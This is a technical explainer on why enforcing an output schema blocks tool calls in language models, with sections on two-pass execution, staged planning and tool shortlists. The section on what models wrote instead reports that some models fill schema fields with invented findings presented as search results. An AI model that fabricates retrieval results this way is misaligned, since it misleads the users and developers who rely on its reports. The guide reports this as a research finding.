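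A cheaper arrangement uses the second model only when ordinary code fails. The benchmark *M-GATE* (2026) asks models yes-or-no questions about grammar. A simple parser checks whether each reply begins with "yes" or "no", and if it doesn't, Claude Haiku 4.5 classifies it. Fewer than 2% of replies needed this second step, and the researchers found no errors in the roughly 50 cases they checked per language. Tool calls have many more possible values than yes and no, so a second model would make more mistakes with them. It would also need a way to report that the text contains no call, or it could turn an ordinary answer into an action.

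## Can enforcing an output schema stop a model from calling tools?

Yes, serving software that enforces an output schema from the first token of a reply can block the tokens that start a tool call. In a June 2026 study, six models with publicly available weights called tools in every session without a schema and in no session with one. The largest had 397 billion parameters, so the problem isn't limited to small models. A developer can avoid it by applying the schema only after the model has finished its tool calls, which requires an extra request.

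### How constrained decoding works

Developers enforce a schema when another program will read the model's answer. Suppose a travel app needs the Tokyo forecast as a JSON object with two fields, a number called `temperature` and a text called `weather`. The serving software can guarantee this format as follows:

1. Before the model starts, the software turns the schema into a state machine, which is a map of every position in the output and what may come next. At the start, only an opening brace may come next. After the brace, only the quotation mark that opens a field name may follow.
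2. The model computes a score for every token it knows, as it would without a schema.
3. The state machine lists the tokens allowed at the current position, and the software changes the score of every other token to minus infinity. This step is called masking.
4. The software converts the scores into probabilities, picks a token and moves the state machine to the next position. Steps 2 to 4 repeat until the object is complete.

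The conversion in step 4 uses this formula, where z is a token's score and the sum covers all tokens:

p(token) = exp(z) ÷ sum of exp(z) over all tokens

Since exp(−∞) is zero, a blocked token has no chance of appearing, however high its original score. The table shows the calculation for the first token of the Tokyo reply, using invented scores and only three candidates.

| Candidate token | Score | Probability without the mask | Score after masking | Probability with the mask |
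|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opening tag of a tool call | 8 | 95.0% | −∞ | 0% |
| `The` | 5 | 4.7% | −∞ | 0% |
| `{` | 2 | 0.2% | 2 | 100% |

This model would almost always call the forecast tool without the schema, but the schema forces it to open the JSON object and then fill in a temperature it has not looked up.

A model that writes its calls as plain JSON is also blocked, but one step later. The mask allows the opening brace but blocks the label that follows it in a call, such as "name", because the travel app's schema has no field with that label.

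### The Constraint Tax study

Li, Zhang and Lv (2026) describe in *Constraint Tax in Open-Weight LLMs* a foreign-trade inquiry agent that stopped calling its tools whenever they enforced an output schema. To find out why, they gave seven models an inquiry from a US importer about 2,000 reels of LED strip lights. They prompted each model to search the web for the buyer's background, look up product standards in a knowledge base and write an analysis. The schema required fields for buyer background, product analysis, recommendations and key findings.

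Each model ran with the same prompts under three conditions: tools only, tools and the schema, and the schema only. The table shows how many sessions included a tool call and how often the output matched the schema when the model had no tools.

| Model | Total parameters | Called a tool: tools only | Called a tool: tools and schema | Valid output: schema only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | Undisclosed | 100% | 100% | 100% |
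| GPT-OSS-20B | 20 billion | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, on SGLang | 35 billion | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, on vLLM | 35 billion | 100% | 0% | 80% |
| Nemotron 3 Super | 120 billion | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | 122 billion | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| Qwen3-VL-235B-Thinking | 235 billion | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| Qwen3.5-397B-A17B | 397 billion | 100% | 0% | 100% |

SGLang, like vLLM, is a program that runs open models. None of the open models in the study is small by total parameter count, although GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3.6-35B-A3B have fewer than 4 billion active parameters. The study therefore didn't measure small models directly. But a mask doesn't depend on a model's size, so a small model on the same server should lose its tool calls too.

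Each percentage comes from only five sessions, all with the LED inquiry. A model with a true call rate of 45% would have about a 5% chance of making no calls in five independent sessions (0.55⁵), so a rate that high is hard to rule out for any one model. The difference between conditions is stronger evidence. If the schema had no effect, the chance that all five sessions with calls would fall in the tools-only condition would be 1 in 252.

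The researchers also ran more than 200 queries on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, covering ten companies and eight markets, with both tools and the output schema enabled. None produced a tool call, so the model's tool-call rate under these conditions is probably no higher than about 1.5%.

They then tried three kinds of change, none of which restored any calls:

- **Smaller schemas.** They tested schemas with one to three fields, five to ten, and more than twenty.
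- **Stronger demands for a call.** They required tool use in the user's message, in the system prompt and through the "required" setting.
- **Further training.** They tested four trained versions of the model, three with 200 examples each and one with 6,000. One of the four used reinforcement learning.

The researchers don't report how many sessions each of these tests used. A mask would explain almost all of the results. A schema with one field blocks the tool-call tag at the start, just as one with twenty does. Instructions and training can raise the tag's score, but the software replaces it with minus infinity. The result for the "required" setting is harder to explain, because some servers drop the answer schema when a developer forces a call.

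### What the models wrote instead

Li and colleagues sort the replies into five kinds.

| Kind | What the reply contains |
|---|---|
| Empty compliance | Valid JSON with empty or placeholder fields, mainly from GPT-OSS-20B |
| Simulated retrieval | Invented findings presented as search results, mainly from Qwen3.5-122B-A10B |
| Intent without action | A field such as `"need_search": true`, but no search |
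| Tool-free hallucination | Fluent, unsupported claims, with no sign that information is missing |
| Frozen required tool | An answer without a call, even though the developer required one |

The last kind describes the request settings more than the content, so it can overlap with the others. The researchers give no counts, so it is unclear how often a model invents findings instead of leaving fields empty.

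All of these replies can pass a schema check. A simple rule can reject empty fields, but not invented findings. The schema can also encourage a model to invent values. If `temperature` must be a number, a model without a forecast has no valid way to report that the value is missing. Allowing `null` would let the model do so.

### Blocked tokens or changed priorities?

Li and colleagues attribute the missing calls mainly to the mask. They also propose that a model given both tools and a schema may put the schema first, a hypothesis they call constraint priority inversion. The results don't require this hypothesis, because the mask would reduce calls to zero however likely the model was to search without it. The call counts therefore can't be used to infer the model's priorities.

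The direct evidence for the mask is good but narrow. The researchers traced a request through the SGLang 0.5.9 code and found that the state machine blocked `<`, the character that begins a Qwen tool call, at all three positions they checked: the start of the reply, the start of a field name and the start of a value. They wrongly conclude that `<` can never appear in valid JSON. A JSON text value can contain it, so a model could write the tag inside the `buyer_background` field, for example. The researchers found no tags in more than 200 replies, and their finding about the start of the reply still holds.

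The researchers did not trace the mask for GPT-OSS-20B, which marks its tool calls differently, or for the two largest models, which ran on cloud services. The mask is still the likely reason these models failed to call tools, because a reply that must begin with a JSON object cannot begin with any model family's tool-call markers.

Some of the researchers' evidence for a cause inside the model is weak. They cite matching results from SGLang and vLLM to rule out the serving software, but both programs built their masks with the same library, XGrammar. The `need_search` replies don't show a change in the model's priorities either. The four-field schema in the main test has no `need_search` field and forbids extra fields, so these replies must come from a different schema. If the field in that schema recorded whether a search was needed, "true" was the correct answer.

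The schema may not have been in the models' input, in which case they couldn't have prioritized it. The published prompt for the main test never mentions JSON, and the researchers turned on the schema through a separate setting in the request. SGLang advises developers to describe the format in the prompt as well, which suggests that the software doesn't always add that description itself.

The researchers could have tested the hypothesis directly by adding a fourth condition, with the schema described in the prompt but not enforced, and counting the tool calls. The mask would be the whole explanation if the models had kept calling tools, but if they had stopped, the format request itself would have changed their behaviour.

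A format request can suppress tool calls in some models even without a mask. In Modrzejewski and Radzikowski's experiments, which did not involve a schema, Qwen2.5-72B almost stopped calling a tool when the question asked for only the letter of the answer. A developer who finds missing calls should test the format request and the mask separately, because changing the server's settings would help only if the mask is the cause.

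GPT-5.4-mini's perfect score may reflect how OpenAI's software enforces the schema rather than better judgement by the model. The software may use a grammar that allows tool calls, or it may apply the schema only to the final answer. The researchers couldn't check either possibility.

### Whether current servers still block calls

In vLLM, whether enforcing an output schema stops tool calls depends on the tool-call setting. A code change that he-yufeng proposed in April 2026, titled *fix*, describes this failure under the "auto" setting, which makes tool calls optional. When a request includes tools and asks for JSON output, vLLM returns an empty list of calls and a direct answer in JSON.

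When a developer sets tool calls to "required" or names a specific function, vLLM's source code replaces the answer schema with one built from the tools. A server running that code should therefore produce a call, which conflicts with the study's 0% under "required". Li and colleagues don't say which server they used for that test. If it was SGLang, the result may depend on which constraint the software kept, because SGLang accepts only one output constraint per request and also uses a grammar to force calls. Its manual does not cover what happens when a request has both tools and an answer schema.

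The proposed vLLM change would drop the answer schema whenever tools are available and calls are optional. The model could then call tools, but its final answer would no longer be guaranteed to follow the schema. One maintainer approved the change in May 2026, but it was still awaiting a decision in June.

A developer working on a related part of vLLM got a different result. With strict checking of tool arguments turned on, requests that also had an answer schema failed with an error message that only one constraint was allowed. The error is inconvenient but safer than a valid-looking answer based on no data.

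No published test shows what the current versions of vLLM and SGLang do with such requests. A developer can check a server by sending the Tokyo question about twenty times with the tool alone and twenty times with both the tool and the schema. If the model calls the tool every time in the first set and never in the second, the schema is preventing the calls, whether by masking tokens or by changing the prompt.

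Constrained decoding doesn't have to block tool calls. A state machine can start with two branches, one for the tag that opens a call and one for the brace that opens the answer. The model can generate either one, and the software then enforces the matching format. NVIDIA's *Structural Tag (Guided Decoding for Tool Calls)*, part of the manual for its Dynamo serving software, describes a setting that does this. The setting is off by default, and the manual gives no figures for its effect on call rates.

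A more common method leaves ordinary text unconstrained and applies the mask only inside a call. Once the model writes the opening tag, the software restricts the function name and arguments until the closing tag. The source code of vLLM includes such a grammar for GLM-4.7. The method could prevent much of the broken JSON that small Qwen2.5 models produced in Wang and Sang's test. It would do little for the 1.5-billion-parameter model, which rarely wrote the tags.

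These grammars can also cause failures. According to XGrammar's *Tool Calling and Reasoning*, its grammars normally accept an opening tag that the model spells out from several ordinary tokens. A parser that looks for the single dedicated token would then miss the call. In a forum post titled *tool_choice*, a user of GLM-5.2 on vLLM 0.24.0 reports that calls worked normally under the "auto" setting, but requests under "required" crashed or ran until they timed out. The user suspects that the grammar did not allow a special token the model uses when it reasons.

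### Two-pass execution

The remedy that Li and colleagues recommend works on any server that supports tool calls and schemas separately. They call it transparent two-pass execution:

1. In the first pass, the harness offers the tools and sets no schema. The model makes its calls, and the harness runs them and saves the results.
2. In the second pass, the harness switches the tools off and turns the schema on. It sends the original request and the saved results, and the model writes the formatted answer.

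For the Tokyo question, the model would call `get_forecast` in the first pass and receive 9 degrees and rain. In the second pass, it would put those values into the `temperature` and `weather` fields. Unlike in two-stage parsing, where a second model extracts data from the first model's text, the model that writes the JSON here receives the tool results directly.

The researchers added the method to their live agent and tested it on the same kinds of task. The share of sessions with a tool call rose from 0% to 100%, with five to eight calls in each, and all the answers still fitted the schema. They also report that "end-to-end success" rose from 0% to 100%, but they define success as making at least one call and producing valid output, so a session would count even if the model searched for the wrong company. They don't report the number of sessions or separate results for each model.

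Two-pass execution removes the block on calls, but it can't make a model call a tool it would have skipped anyway. Qwen2.5-7B skipped 28.5% of the calls it needed in ToolFailBench. If it skipped a call in the first pass, the second pass would still force it to fill in every required field, and the harness would receive a correctly formatted guess. For tasks that need a tool, the harness should confirm that the right call succeeded before starting the second pass.

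The second pass can't look anything up either. If the first pass retrieved the temperature but not the chance of rain, requiring a field for the chance of rain can lead the model to make one up. The schema should allow missing values, so that the harness can return to the first pass when a value is missing.

#### What the second pass costs

The researchers count two rounds of model use instead of one, but they publish no measurements of time or tokens. They seem to count the whole first pass as one round. An agent that makes six calls in sequence needs six replies for the calls and usually a seventh to finish, with or without a schema. The second pass adds one more reply to that total.

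To produce that extra reply, the model has to process the request and all the results again. If the request takes 1,000 tokens and six results take 500 each, the second pass processes at least 4,000 tokens to produce a short JSON object. A harness could avoid some of this processing by checking the final text of the first pass against the schema and running the second pass only if the text doesn't match.

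Servers can also do less work by reusing earlier computation when two prompts begin with the same text. Tool descriptions usually come near the beginning, so removing them prevents this reuse. When the developer forbids tool calls, vLLM keeps the descriptions in the prompt by default, while Dynamo removes them. But keeping them has a drawback if the software also blocks the tokens that start a call. NVIDIA warns that a model that has tool descriptions in its prompt but can't call the tools may write awkward phrases or fragments of tool calls. The same could happen inside the text fields of a second-pass answer.

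A developer can sometimes avoid the second pass by turning the final answer into a tool. The harness would offer `get_forecast` and `submit_answer`, whose arguments are the fields the travel app needs. With the setting at "required", the model could either look up the forecast or submit an answer, and the server would enforce the format of both calls. The harness would have to reject an answer submitted before the forecast arrived, including one in the same reply as the forecast call. Li and colleagues did not test this design.

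### Do format limits make answers worse?

The missing tool calls are part of an older dispute about whether strict formats make a model's answers worse. Li and colleagues trace the term "constraint tax" to a 2026 study of small models by Ray, who found that strict schemas produced more valid outputs but could make the answers less accurate. They also cite a 2025 paper by Deng and colleagues, who argue that imposing a format while a model solves a problem can interfere with the solution.

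One way a mask could make an answer worse is by removing the answer the model would have given. For example, if a forecast gives a 50% chance of rain and the schema has a true-or-false field called `rain`, the model has to choose one, and a travel app using the result receives a more certain answer than the forecast gave. Adding "possible" as a third value would solve this.

A mask can also make the model answer too early. Many models solve hard problems more reliably if they write out their reasoning first. If the schema puts `answer` before `explanation` and the mask enforces that order, the model must write its answer before any reasoning. It would help to put the explanation first, or to start the mask only after the model has finished reasoning. XGrammar's built-in grammars for several model families include an unconstrained section for reasoning before the answer or tool call.

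Strict formats can help because a program can't use a reply it can't read. Even with a forgiving parser, Shahriar and Mastoi's very small models produced only 268 correct calls in 1,000 replies. A mask that made all 1,000 replies readable would have produced more correct calls if at least 27% of them were right. But a mask can hurt a model that already follows the format. If 98% of the model's replies are readable and 90% of those are correct, it succeeds 88% of the time. A mask that made every reply readable but lowered accuracy to 85% would reduce that success rate.

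Small models tend to have more to gain from a mask because they break formats more often, but they may also have more to lose if Ray's result holds generally. A fair test would give one model the same prompt and schema with the mask on and off, allow it to reason first in both cases, and count unreadable replies as failures.

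## Does planning in stages help a small model?

Planning in stages makes some small models more accurate, but there seems to be no published test of whether it makes them skip fewer tool calls. In the closest experiment, two small models solved maths problems with tools. Writing a brief plan first raised Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy on problems of every length, while Llama-3-8B improved on some lengths and got worse on others. When the plan must fit a schema, small models often fail to write a valid one, and these failures can lower accuracy by more than planning raises it.

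### Three ways to organise the work

Suppose a user asks whether tomorrow will be warmer in Tokyo or in the city where their sister lives. The agent has to get the Tokyo forecast, look up the sister's city, get that city's forecast and compare the two.

An agent that works step by step reads each result before choosing its next action. The best-known version is ReAct, a 2022 method in which the model writes a short thought before each action. The model can stop after any result, so it might get the Tokyo forecast and then guess the rest.

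An agent with a full plan writes all its calls before the harness runs any of them:

```text
$1 = get_forecast(city="Tokyo", date="2026-12-06")
$2 = find_city(person="sister")
$3 = get_forecast(city=$2, date="2026-12-06")
$4 = compare($1, $3)
```

Here `$2` stands for the result of the second step, and ordinary code fills it in once the lookup has finished. The harness can run the first two steps at the same time because neither needs the other's result.

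Otani, Bhutani and colleagues (2026), in *Do Agents Need to Plan Step-by-Step?*, describe the difference as one of timing:

- Step by step: next call = model(question, all earlier calls and results)
- Full plan: all calls = model(question)
- New plan after a failure: remaining calls = model(question, all earlier calls and results)

A full planner that can replan therefore uses the same information as a step-by-step agent, but only when something goes wrong.

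*Small LLMs Are Weak Tool Learners* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2024) describes a pipeline that divides the work among three specialised models. The planner decides what to do next and ends its message with an instruction to call a tool, write the answer or give up. The caller writes the tool call, and the summariser writes the answer. The planner runs again after each result, so the system still works step by step. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (October 2026) lists a similar arrangement as one of the two usual designs for tool use. In the other, a single model writes its calls directly.

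Staged planning separates choosing the calls from making them, whereas two-pass execution separates making the calls from formatting the answer.

### What a written plan can catch

A plan gives a small model less to do at once, because it can choose the tools in one reply and write each call in the exact format later. Before any tool runs, ordinary code can check that every tool named in the plan exists and that every reference such as `$2` points to an earlier step. If the developer knows that a comparison needs two forecasts, code can also reject a plan with only one forecast.

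A plan can prevent an agent from stopping early. In *An LLM Compiler for Parallel Function Calling*, Kim, Moon and colleagues (2024) asked GPT-3.5 Turbo which of four films was most similar to four others, a task that requires eight searches. With ReAct, the model stopped before completing all eight in about 85% of cases. With a full plan, it completed them in 99% of cases, and its accuracy rose from 68.6% to 77.1%. Adding a warning against stopping early to the ReAct prompt raised accuracy to only 72.5%.

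This is the clearest evidence that planning can reduce missing calls, although most of the improvement would not show up in the usual skip rate, which counts only tasks with no executed call. A separate plan may not have been essential, since OpenAI's parallel calling feature, which lets a model request several tools in one reply, reached 77.0% without one. The benefit seems to come from having the model commit to all the searches before any result can lead it to stop. GPT-3.5 Turbo's size is undisclosed, and the open model in the study had 70 billion parameters, so neither result comes from a model known to be small.

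Code can't catch every bad plan. *DisasterBench* (2026), a test of planning for disaster response, classified the first error in plans from 14 models. The error was a wrong tool in 48.8% of cases, a problem with how inputs were linked to steps in 35.8%, and a fault in the plan's structure in 15.4%. A program can detect a link to a step that doesn't exist, but it can't detect that a plan uses the wrong one of two available tools without some information about the task.

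A model may not carry out its plan, even if the plan is good. The execution-stage prompt in *FlowMind* (2026), a system for generating workflows, still tells the model not to finish without calling a function. A harness could enforce this more reliably by using the setting that forces a call to a named tool at each step. The model could then skip a call only by leaving it out of the plan.

### How errors accumulate

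If each of the four steps in the Tokyo comparison succeeds 90% of the time and the errors are independent, the chance that all four succeed is 0.9⁴, or about 66%. The same calculation applies to a pipeline of four roles in which each depends on the one before.

Checks can recover much of the loss. If *p* is the chance that a step succeeds, *d* is the share of errors that a check detects, and the model gets one more attempt after each detected error, then:

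chance of success per step = p + (1 − p) × d × p

| Check after each step | Each step succeeds | All four succeed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | 66% |
| Detects half of errors | 94.5% | 80% |
| Detects every error | 99% | 96% |

These figures assume that the check never rejects a correct step and that a second attempt is as likely to succeed as the first. The second attempt is often less likely to succeed, because a model may repeat its mistake, as Granite 4 Small did when it omitted the same brace from 20 calls.

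*Agent Planning Benchmark* (2026) tested models on planning one, two or three steps ahead. The accuracy of Qwen3-VL-32B, which has 32 billion parameters, fell quickly, from 74% for one step to 61% for two and 45% for three. If its errors at each step had been independent, its accuracy would have been 55% for two steps and 41% for three. The model did slightly better, probably because its errors cluster in the harder tasks.

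Compounding errors do the most damage when a pipeline adds steps the task didn't need. If a single reply is right 75% of the time, four roles in sequence must each succeed about 93% of the time to match it. Splitting the work helps only if it makes each part much easier, or if the checks between the parts catch many errors.

### Plans that must fit a schema

Orogat, Rostam and Mansour (2026), in *Architectural Design, Not Only Model Intelligence, Governs Multi-Agent LLM Performance*, tested whether a plan's format affects how much it helps. They gave ten models the same questions under three conditions. In the first, the model answered without a plan. In the second, CrewAI, a popular program for building agents, asked the model for a plan that fitted a schema and added the plan to the question. In the third, the model wrote a plan in ordinary language, with no required format.

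The questions came from three datasets: GSM8K (arithmetic word problems), CommonsenseQA (multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge) and MATH (harder mathematics problems). The table gives GSM8K results for seven of the models. All values are percentages, and the last column shows how often the model's output broke CrewAI's schema.

| Model | Accuracy, no plan | Accuracy, schema plan | Accuracy, free-form plan | Schema failures |
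|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-7B | 13.0 | 3.4 | 28.7 | 84.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 65.6 | 60.3 | 71.9 | 10.5 |
| Phi-4-14B | 93.3 | 86.7 | 83.5 | 6.1 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 94.6 | 91.6 | 87.6 | 2.4 |
| GPT-4o mini | 86.5 | 90.8 | 84.2 | 0.0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 94.2 | 80.7 | 78.2 | 0.0 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 97.7 | 97.1 | 96.8 | 0.0 |

For the two small models in the table, a schema plan lowered accuracy and a free-form plan raised it. DeepSeek-7B, the third small model, fell from 27.0% to 18.0% with a schema plan. On CommonsenseQA, a schema plan lowered Qwen-7B's accuracy from 69.9% to 37.6%, while a free-form plan raised it to 74.0%. Free-form plans sometimes lowered accuracy too. With one, Llama-3.1-8B rose from 25% to 37% on a sample of 100 MATH problems but lost 4.7 points on CommonsenseQA, and DeepSeek-7B fell from 9% to 4% on MATH.

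The free-form plans had no format failures on any dataset because they didn't have to follow a format. More usefully, small models were often more accurate without the schema.

Orogat and colleagues attribute the losses in all but the strongest models mainly to format failures. This explanation is convincing for Qwen-7B, but it can't account for the losses in GPT-4.1, which never broke the schema and still lost 13.5 points on GSM8K and 26 on MATH. On GSM8K, a free-form plan hurt GPT-4.1 even more. If a model already solves most problems, a plan may hurt it by committing it to a poor approach before it has worked through the details.

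Qwen-7B's 84.7% failure rate is also a poor guide to newer models of the same size. The model solved only 13% of the GSM8K problems without a plan, far below the 75% that Qwen2.5-7B achieved in another 2026 study.

Planning also took extra time. With a schema plan, Llama-3.1-8B took 6.3 times as long on GSM8K and 31 times as long on CommonsenseQA. With a free-form plan, it took 1.3 times as long on GSM8K and 4.2 times as long on CommonsenseQA. Claude Opus 5 had no trouble with the schema but took 9 to 15 times as long with a schema plan, with no gain in accuracy.

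None of these questions required tools. The study's only evidence about skipped calls is a small trial in which GPT-4o mini was asked to plan a trip. When the prompt described a tool as optional, the model never called it and produced no valid plan. When the prompt was reworded to name the tool as the way to find prices, with no planning stage added, the model called it and finished the task.

### Five roles against two calls

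Prajapati and Mohite (2026), in *Two Calls Beat Five Agents*, tested a five-role pipeline on Qwen2.5-7B, running on an ordinary computer. The same model played each role in turn: a refiner that restated the task, a planner, a worker that solved it, a checker, and a judge that wrote the final answer. Each role passed its output to the next as JSON in one version and as plain text in the other.

The researchers compared both versions with a single direct reply and with a two-call method, in which the model answers and then checks its answer. They used GSM8K and HumanEval, in which models write short Python functions. Neither test involves tool calling, so the results concern the handover between stages rather than the decision to use a tool.

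| Method | GSM8K accuracy | Time per problem | HumanEval accuracy | Time per problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One direct reply | 75.0% | 4.7 s | 96.3% | 7.1 s |
| Five roles, JSON | 45.0% | 57.5 s | 56.0% | 920 s |
| Five roles, plain text | 82.0% | 30.4 s | 81.7% | 35.4 s |
| Two calls | 86.2% | 6.5 s | 66.5% | 15.5 s |
| Two calls, revised for code | not tested | not tested | 95.1% | 6.3 s |

The JSON pipeline did far worse than a single reply on both tests. Prajapati and Mohite report that the model wrote malformed JSON 30–40% of the time. If the errors were independent, the chance of five valid messages in a row would be 8–17%. When the harness couldn't parse a message, it passed the raw text to the next role, which had to work from fragments of JSON mixed with reasoning.

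Switching from JSON to plain text recovered 37 points on GSM8K and about 26 on HumanEval. The researchers credit the change of format alone, but they also rewrote the prompts for each role, adding cues such as numbered steps. They also tested the JSON version on fewer problems, 200 instead of 500 for GSM8K and 50 instead of 164 for HumanEval. The difference is so large that the format probably explains most of it, but not necessarily all.

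Despite the paper's title, the second call contributed little. On GSM8K, the first call already scored 85.4%, and the second corrected five answers and spoiled one. The first call alone was more accurate than the direct reply, presumably because of its prompt. A developer who added four more roles before improving the prompt would have ended up with a slower and less accurate system.

On HumanEval, the first call produced 156 correct functions out of 164, and the second call reduced that to 109. It fixed four of the eight wrong functions but broke 51 correct ones, because its prompt told the model always to present a final function, and the model rewrote code that already worked. Without that instruction, the second call fixed two functions and broke none.

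The earlier arithmetic about checks has limits, because a check that often changes correct work can be worse than no check, especially when most of the work is already correct. For tool calls, it is safer to have code test a definite condition, such as whether a required argument is missing, than to have a small model review and possibly rewrite its own call.

### When planning repays its cost

Otani and colleagues compared writing a full plan first with acting step by step, using real tool calls. Their agents answered questions by searching structured databases or Wikipedia. If a call failed, the full planner wrote a new plan for the remaining steps.

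Full plans and step-by-step calling had similar accuracy in most cases, but full plans usually used a third to a half as many input tokens. On one database test with 27 tools, GPT-4.1 mini scored 80.4% with full plans, using about 44,000 input tokens per question, and 80.6% step by step, using about 119,000. A step-by-step agent uses more because the harness resends the tool descriptions and the growing history before every call.

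Full plans also reduced repetition. On a database test called GrailQA, Gemini 3 Flash repeated an identical call in 29.3% of tasks when it worked step by step and in 1.9% with a full plan. Its accuracy was 69.1% step by step and 84.5% with a full plan. After a failed search, a step-by-step agent only has to choose its next move, so it can easily repeat the search. Having to write a complete route to the answer may push a planner towards a different approach.

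Acting step by step worked better than following a full plan in at least one case. On sets of Wikipedia questions, Qwen3-235B scored 61.5% acting step by step and 51.7% with full plans. Replanning began only after a call failed, so a search that returned the wrong page without an error could misdirect the rest of the plan.

These results may not carry over to small models. The smallest model of known size had 235 billion parameters, and every model saw ten worked examples. Constrained decoding also forced every model to write its calls as JSON, so no call could fail because a model wrote broken JSON or ordinary prose.

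Counting replies shows another difficulty. For a task with *n* calls in sequence, the model must write:

- *n* + 1 replies when it works step by step, one for each call and one for the answer
- 2 replies when it writes every call in a full plan, one for the plan and one for the answer
- *n* + 2 replies when it writes an outline first and then each call separately

The Tokyo comparison needs three calls before the final answer, which takes four replies with ReAct. Writing all the calls at once reduces that to two replies, but is harder for a small model. Planning one decision at a time is easier but takes five replies. A task with a single call gains almost nothing from either kind of plan.

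*Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (Miro-Lopez-Feliu, Miró López-Feliu and colleagues, October 2026) gives a less favourable picture of planning. The researchers tested four OpenAI and Google models of undisclosed size, including GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, on 50 tasks they had written, such as moving hospital patients between wards. Forty of the tasks had a solution. The researchers used a program to check whether every action was allowed.

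At best, complete plans solved 78% of the solvable tasks, while the best step-by-step agent solved 40%. This is compatible with the near-equal scores in Otani's study, because Otani's agents could try again after a failed call, whereas one forbidden action ended the task in this study. The step-by-step agents could also check the current state before acting, and their instructions advised them to do so when unsure, but they checked before only 7.3% of their actions. Skipping this check resembles skipping a call in a longer task, and working one step at a time did not prevent it.

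The study also tested Plan-and-Solve, a prompting method in which the model lists a few subgoals before writing the full plan. This method used about twice as many tokens as a direct request.

| Model | Direct request | Plan-and-Solve |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 57.5% | 75.0% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 45.0% | 65.0% |
| GPT-4o mini | 12.5% | 17.5% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite | 25.0% | 22.5% |

The cheaper model from each company gained little or nothing. None of the differences remained statistically significant after the researchers corrected for the number of comparisons, but 40 tasks were enough to detect only very large effects. If the pattern is real, asking for subgoals helps most when the model is already fairly good at planning.

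### Evidence from small models

*ToolMATH* (Choi, Lee and colleagues, 2026) provides the closest test of planning and tool use in small models. It turns steps from worked solutions to maths problems into tools, so solving a problem can take several calls, each depending on an earlier one. On a harder set of 329 problems, the paper compares ReAct with a version in which the model writes a brief plan first. The table shows accuracy by number of dependent steps.

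| Steps | Qwen2.5-7B, ReAct | Qwen2.5-7B, plan first | Llama-3-8B, ReAct | Llama-3-8B, plan first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 20% | 40% | 0% | 60% |
| 3 | 45% | 60% | 30% | 23% |
| 4 | 48% | 62% | 42% | 42% |
| 5 | 48% | 54% | 30% | 22% |
| 6 | 51% | 59% | 37% | 34% |
| 7 | 68% | 77% | 41% | 55% |
| 8 or more | 46% | 69% | 46% | 23% |

Qwen improved in every row, by 6 to 23 points. Llama improved in two, stayed the same in one and got worse in four. The shortest and longest groups deserve little weight because, judging by the scores, they contain only about 5 and 13 problems. Qwen's consistent gain is still good evidence that a brief plan can help a model of this size use tools.

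Choi and colleagues compared the methods only by accuracy, so we can't tell whether Qwen made more of the calls it needed or made better ones. They report how often the models called tools on their main set of problems, but only for runs with a plan. With just the relevant tools available, Qwen made no valid call on 11% of the problems and Llama made none on 9%. Some problems can be solved without tools, so not all of these skips were harmful. Qwen got 31% of its no-call answers right, but Llama got almost none right.

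The older study by Shen and colleagues came closer to measuring skipped calls. At each step, they checked whether the model correctly chose between calling a tool, answering and giving up. A single 7-billion-parameter model trained on the task was right 81.9% of the time, and a pipeline of three such models was right 88.9% of the time. The score combines skipped calls with unnecessary ones, so it doesn't show how much either fell.

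Part of that gain comes from the pipeline's extra training, since a single model trained on all three roles reached 85.1%. The researchers also tried training each model only for its own role, without first training it on the whole task. Those models were better than the single model at deciding whether to call a tool or answer, choosing correctly 87.5% of the time. But they picked the right tool in only 45.1% of cases, compared with 53.3% for the single model.

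Planning may also be the wrong stage to give to a small model. *PSE* (2026) divided tool use into planning, selecting tools and running them, and found that planning suffered most when a weaker model took over. *Beyond ReAct* (2025) trained Qwen3-8B to write plans. The model's plans exactly matched the reference on about 80% of easy tasks but only 32% of harder ones. Some of the plans that didn't match may still have worked, but a developer could not rely on such a planner for complex tasks without checking its output.

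Weaker models may gain more from planning than stronger ones. In *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents* (2026), planning raised the success rate of the 30-billion-parameter Nemotron-3 but used more calls and tokens. For two larger models, with 128 and 550 billion parameters, it reduced costs but slightly lowered success. Plan-and-Solve showed the opposite pattern, so the benefit depends on the task and the harness as well as the model's ability.

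A developer can avoid the weakness by supplying the plan, or at least the usual procedure. In *PSE*, Claude Haiku with guidance about the subject area did better overall than the stronger Claude Opus without it. Orogat and colleagues found a similar effect when GPT-4o mini wrote programs to classify data. On a set of Yelp reviews, it scored about 42 out of 100 on a standard measure of accuracy. Calling it a data scientist or asking it to write its own plan made no real difference, but giving it an expert's procedure raised the score to at least 96. Giving a small model a role such as "planner" is therefore unlikely to help unless the prompt also explains how to do the job.

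Planning could increase skipped calls in some models. When Sun and colleagues told Llama models to reason first about whether they needed a tool, the models almost stopped making valid calls. A plan at the start of a reply might have the same effect, although Llama-3-8B still called a tool on 91% of problems after planning in Choi's experiment. A cautious designer would request the plan separately, so that the next reply can begin with a tool call.

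A direct test would give one small model the same tasks with and without that separate request and count missing calls at every step. Each task would have to require several calls, so ToolFailBench would be a poor fit: its tasks usually need only one, which leaves little to plan.

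## How much of the tool decision can ordinary code take over?

Code can take over nearly all of the decision when the developer knows in advance which tool a request needs, but much less when the choice depends on what the request means. The smallest step is to show the model fewer tools. Code can also check the model's calls against a list, build the call from a form that the model fills in, or make a required call itself. As code takes over more, a small model has fewer chances to skip a call, but the developer has to anticipate more.

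### Showing the model fewer tools

An agent connected to several services may have hundreds of tools, and many harnesses describe all of them in every prompt. With a tool shortlist, code first picks the ten or so tools whose descriptions best match the request, and the prompt describes only those.

*Improve SLM tool calling without post-training* (Caldeira, 2026) tested shortlisting tools, using 443 tools and 200 requests from the Berkeley leaderboard. Each model had to reply in its native call format, once with every tool in the prompt and once with a shortlist of about ten. The table shows how often four of the models named the right tool.

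| Model | All 443 tools | Shortlist | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2, 3B | 2.5% | 84.5% | 82 |
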